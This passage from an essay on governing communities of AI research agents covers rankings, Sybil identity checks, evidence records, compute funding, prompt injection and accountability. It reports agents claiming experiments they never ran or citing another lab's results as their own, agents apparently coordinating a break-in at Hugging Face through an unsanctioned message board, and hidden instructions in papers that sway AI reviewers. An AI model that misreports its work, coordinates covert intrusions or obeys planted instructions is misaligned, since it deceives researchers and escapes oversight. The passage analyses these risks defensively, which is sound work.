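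Even an honest ranking can make agents crowd around an early leader, as they did in the 936-agent study's trials. Asaria and colleagues suggest a partial lottery for research grants, in which chance decides between proposals of nearly equal merit. A forum could likewise show threads with similar scores in random order. AgentPanel varies how much of a thread each agent reads, so some agents answer mainly from the original question. This should protect independent opinions but lead to more repetition.

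### Identity checks

Votes and endorsements mean little if one person controls most of the agents. This is called a Sybil attack, and it can be easy. A single agent registered hundreds of thousands of accounts on Moltbook. Moltbook now claims to have more than 200,000 human-verified agents, according to The Slop. EinsteinArena's computing puzzle makes mass registration require much more computing, but it doesn't reveal who owns an agent.

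Verification shows that an agent has a human owner, but that person may own fifty others. A site could therefore count endorsements by owner. If one person owns eight of the ten agents that support a paper, the paper has support from at most three owners. Friends could still lend each other their accounts, and strict checks might put off researchers who prefer to stay anonymous.

Verified identities also don't guarantee that an agent describes its own work correctly. In the community that Asaria and colleagues run, one agent looked at the list of jobs on a shared computing system, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. Each agent had its own identity, but they all used the same machines. Somebody had to be able to trace the numbers back to the experiment to catch the mistake.

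### Records that link claims to evidence

*Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) describes a permanent record for small research communities that use AI agents. Every entry has a named publisher and a date, and nobody can change it. To correct an entry, its publisher adds a new one and explains how it replaces the old one. Later readers can see both the correction and what other agents had relied on before it.

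Arguments in Symposium have a fixed structure. For the causality paper, an agent would state the paper's main claim, that the tested models can tell causal passages from correlational ones. It would also state the claim's scope, such as short passages in English, and then link the claim to the 85% in the results table. The agent could cite that number only if the table's publisher had declared it to be evidence, so nobody could cite a casual remark as a finding.

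The agent could also say what result would count against its claim, such as a keyword program scoring within five points of the model. If it assumed that the passages contained no give-away words, it would state that assumption and give a reason for it. Finally, it would give a verdict and a purpose. Pratt includes the purpose because evidence that justifies another cheap experiment may be far too weak to support a medical recommendation.

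A skeptic that ran the keyword program could publish the score with an opposing argument, and both arguments would stay in the record. That would be much more useful than a reply labelled "challenges", because readers could go straight from the objection to the score behind it.

Symposium's software can detect a missing field or a broken citation but not a bad reason, so an agent can fill in every required field with nonsense. Pratt deliberately leaves judging the reasons to the participants. The paper's examples use invented data, and tests with researchers are still to come, so it is unclear whether agents would use the structure well.

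Detailed records also take a lot of work to read. In the one case study of Clarus, eight agents produced a single paper, and the system logged 589 events and 128 files. Nearly a third of the events (181) were about dividing up the credit. An audit did find that the agents had too little evidence of where some of the experiment's components came from, and the system revised its plan. A person could have stepped in at that point, but the team had switched on automatic approval before the project began.

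Guo and colleagues acknowledge that audits take time and money and can be wrong, and they suggest stricter checks where more is at stake. On Agent4Science, that could mean requiring evidence only for replies that claim to have run something or overturned a result, and letting replies that just ask a question stay informal.

Many AI research systems don't release enough material for such a check. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the logs or random seeds needed to reproduce a particular run. (A seed is a starting number that fixes a program's random choices.) NeuriCo uploads its code and results by default, so Agent4Science would already have some of the material it needs.

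### Control of the computing budget

Experiments use computing time that somebody has to pay for, so people can steer a community of agents by deciding which experiments to fund, without reading every message.

Asaria and colleagues tried this in Research City, a community of about 10,000 agents in which a few hundred lead projects. A human "mayor" announces a topic and a budget but doesn't tell any agent what to work on. Each lead agent decides whether to propose a project. Three AI judges score the proposals separately, one for method, one for value and one for boldness, and the best proposals receive computing time.

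An agent can also decline to do the research by writing an argument against it, and that argument goes into the record. NeuriCo's agents don't have this option. Skeptical agents can apply for money to test other agents' results, and their proposals can win funding whether or not those results turn out to be true.

The mayor asked only for better ways to train language models. Several laboratories chose to study growing a large model from a smaller trained one, and one reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing. Other laboratories in the community tested the claim and did not all agree. Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared Research City with unorganised agents on the same budget, so it is unclear how much the funding system contributed.

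The mayor's attention is limited too. One small call attracted nearly 100 proposals, and spending ten minutes on each would take almost 17 hours. AI judges save that time, but they can have biases that the mayor doesn't notice. The boldness judge gave scores about 12 points lower than the other two judges on a 100-point scale, either because the proposals were timid or because the judge was too harsh.

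Asaria and colleagues suggest charging for applications, limiting the number per laboratory or filtering them before full review. But fees favour agents with rich owners, limits encourage people to register under several names, and filtering means AI does more of the selecting that Tan wanted people to do.

Agent4Science could start much smaller, with a researcher who spends an hour a week reviewing ten tests that agents have proposed in threads and funds the three that seem most likely to change a conclusion. Seven of the ten could come from an AI shortlist and three from a random draw, which would show over time whether the shortlist leaves out good proposals. Choosing by likely effect would also partly address Ferrara's worry about exercises.

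Running the tests that agents propose on the forum would probably be a better use of money than producing more papers. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that agents have made ideas easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. Many of the forum's proposed tests would probably take only a few minutes of computing.

### Prompt injection and security

A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to read as one stream of text, so it can mistake the material for instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a web page, paper or forum post that an agent will read. For example, an author might add a sentence asking AI reviewers to mention only a paper's strengths, and an agent might follow it even though a human reviewer would find it suspicious.

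Forums are unusually exposed to this problem because their agents read so much text from strangers. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction may also repeat it in a reply that other agents read. Filters catch only some of these attacks. EinsteinArena's filter, for instance, checks for harmful content, so it could miss a request for a kind review, which looks harmless.

The damage an attack can do depends on what the agent can access. If it can only post, the worst result may be a dishonest review, but if it can also read its owner's email or spend money, a single post could lead it to reveal private information or buy something. Many assistants of the kind that post on Moltbook can have such access, but an agent doesn't need it to discuss papers. Owners on Agent4Science could therefore avoid much of the risk by giving each agent its own account, a spending limit and no access to private files.

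Agent forums have already had serious security failures. After the breach at Moltbook, owners had to reconnect their agents, presumably because the old logins were no longer secure. Anyone who can post under another agent's name can damage or exploit its reputation, which would also undermine rankings and identity checks. Guo and colleagues list prompt injection, fabricated files and manipulated audits among the remaining risks in Clarus.

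Asaria and colleagues recount how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The best way to improve the discussions is to let agents run a paper's code, which makes their criticism much better. This also creates a security risk, because a stranger's code can do more harm than a stranger's comment. A site could run the code on an isolated machine with no internet connection or passwords and send the agent only the output. The output could still contain a hidden instruction, so the agent that reads it should have few permissions.

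### Who answers for a false claim?

Suppose an agent replies to the causality paper, claiming that it reran the code and got 52% instead of 85%, when it never ran the code. The agent's operator, the lab that runs the site and the company that made the language model could share responsibility for the false claim.

In ordinary publishing, the human authors answer for a paper even if AI helped write it. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a paper that researchers produced with an agent system and presented at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. They checked and edited the work before submitting it, and they "remain responsible" for its methods and claims. That seems fair because they had read it, but an operator on Agent4Science may never have seen the reply about the 52%.

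The operator still seems the best person to hold responsible first, because they created the agent and can stop it. But operators can't realistically approve every comment. Someone with 30 agents that each post twice a day would need about an hour a day to read all 60 comments, at a minute each. It would be more reasonable to require operators to respond to complaints, post corrections and switch off an agent that keeps inventing results. They could also approve the small number of replies in which an agent claims to have run an experiment.

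Accountability requires a person whom others can contact. In Symposium, whoever publishes an entry is responsible for it, but the publisher can be an agent or even a simple program. A name on an entry helps readers trace a mistake, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can bear the consequences, which Tan thinks a machine cannot do.

Unlike an individual operator, the site can attach a correction to the false reply, warn agents that have cited it, and suspend an agent whose owner doesn't respond. The Chicago lab is in an awkward position because it also makes NeuriCo and Flamebird. Somebody outside the lab should probably decide complaints about the lab's own papers or programs.

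The company behind the model cannot reasonably be held responsible for every reply, since it didn't choose the persona or the thread. Its responsibility is greater when the same model invents results for many operators, because none of them can fix the model. This fault may well be common, since about half of the AI-written papers that Lee and colleagues examined claimed work that the agent had not done. Agent4Science could help identify it by recording which model wrote each post and reporting repeated failures to the company. Courts might divide legal liability differently, and the answer could vary by country.
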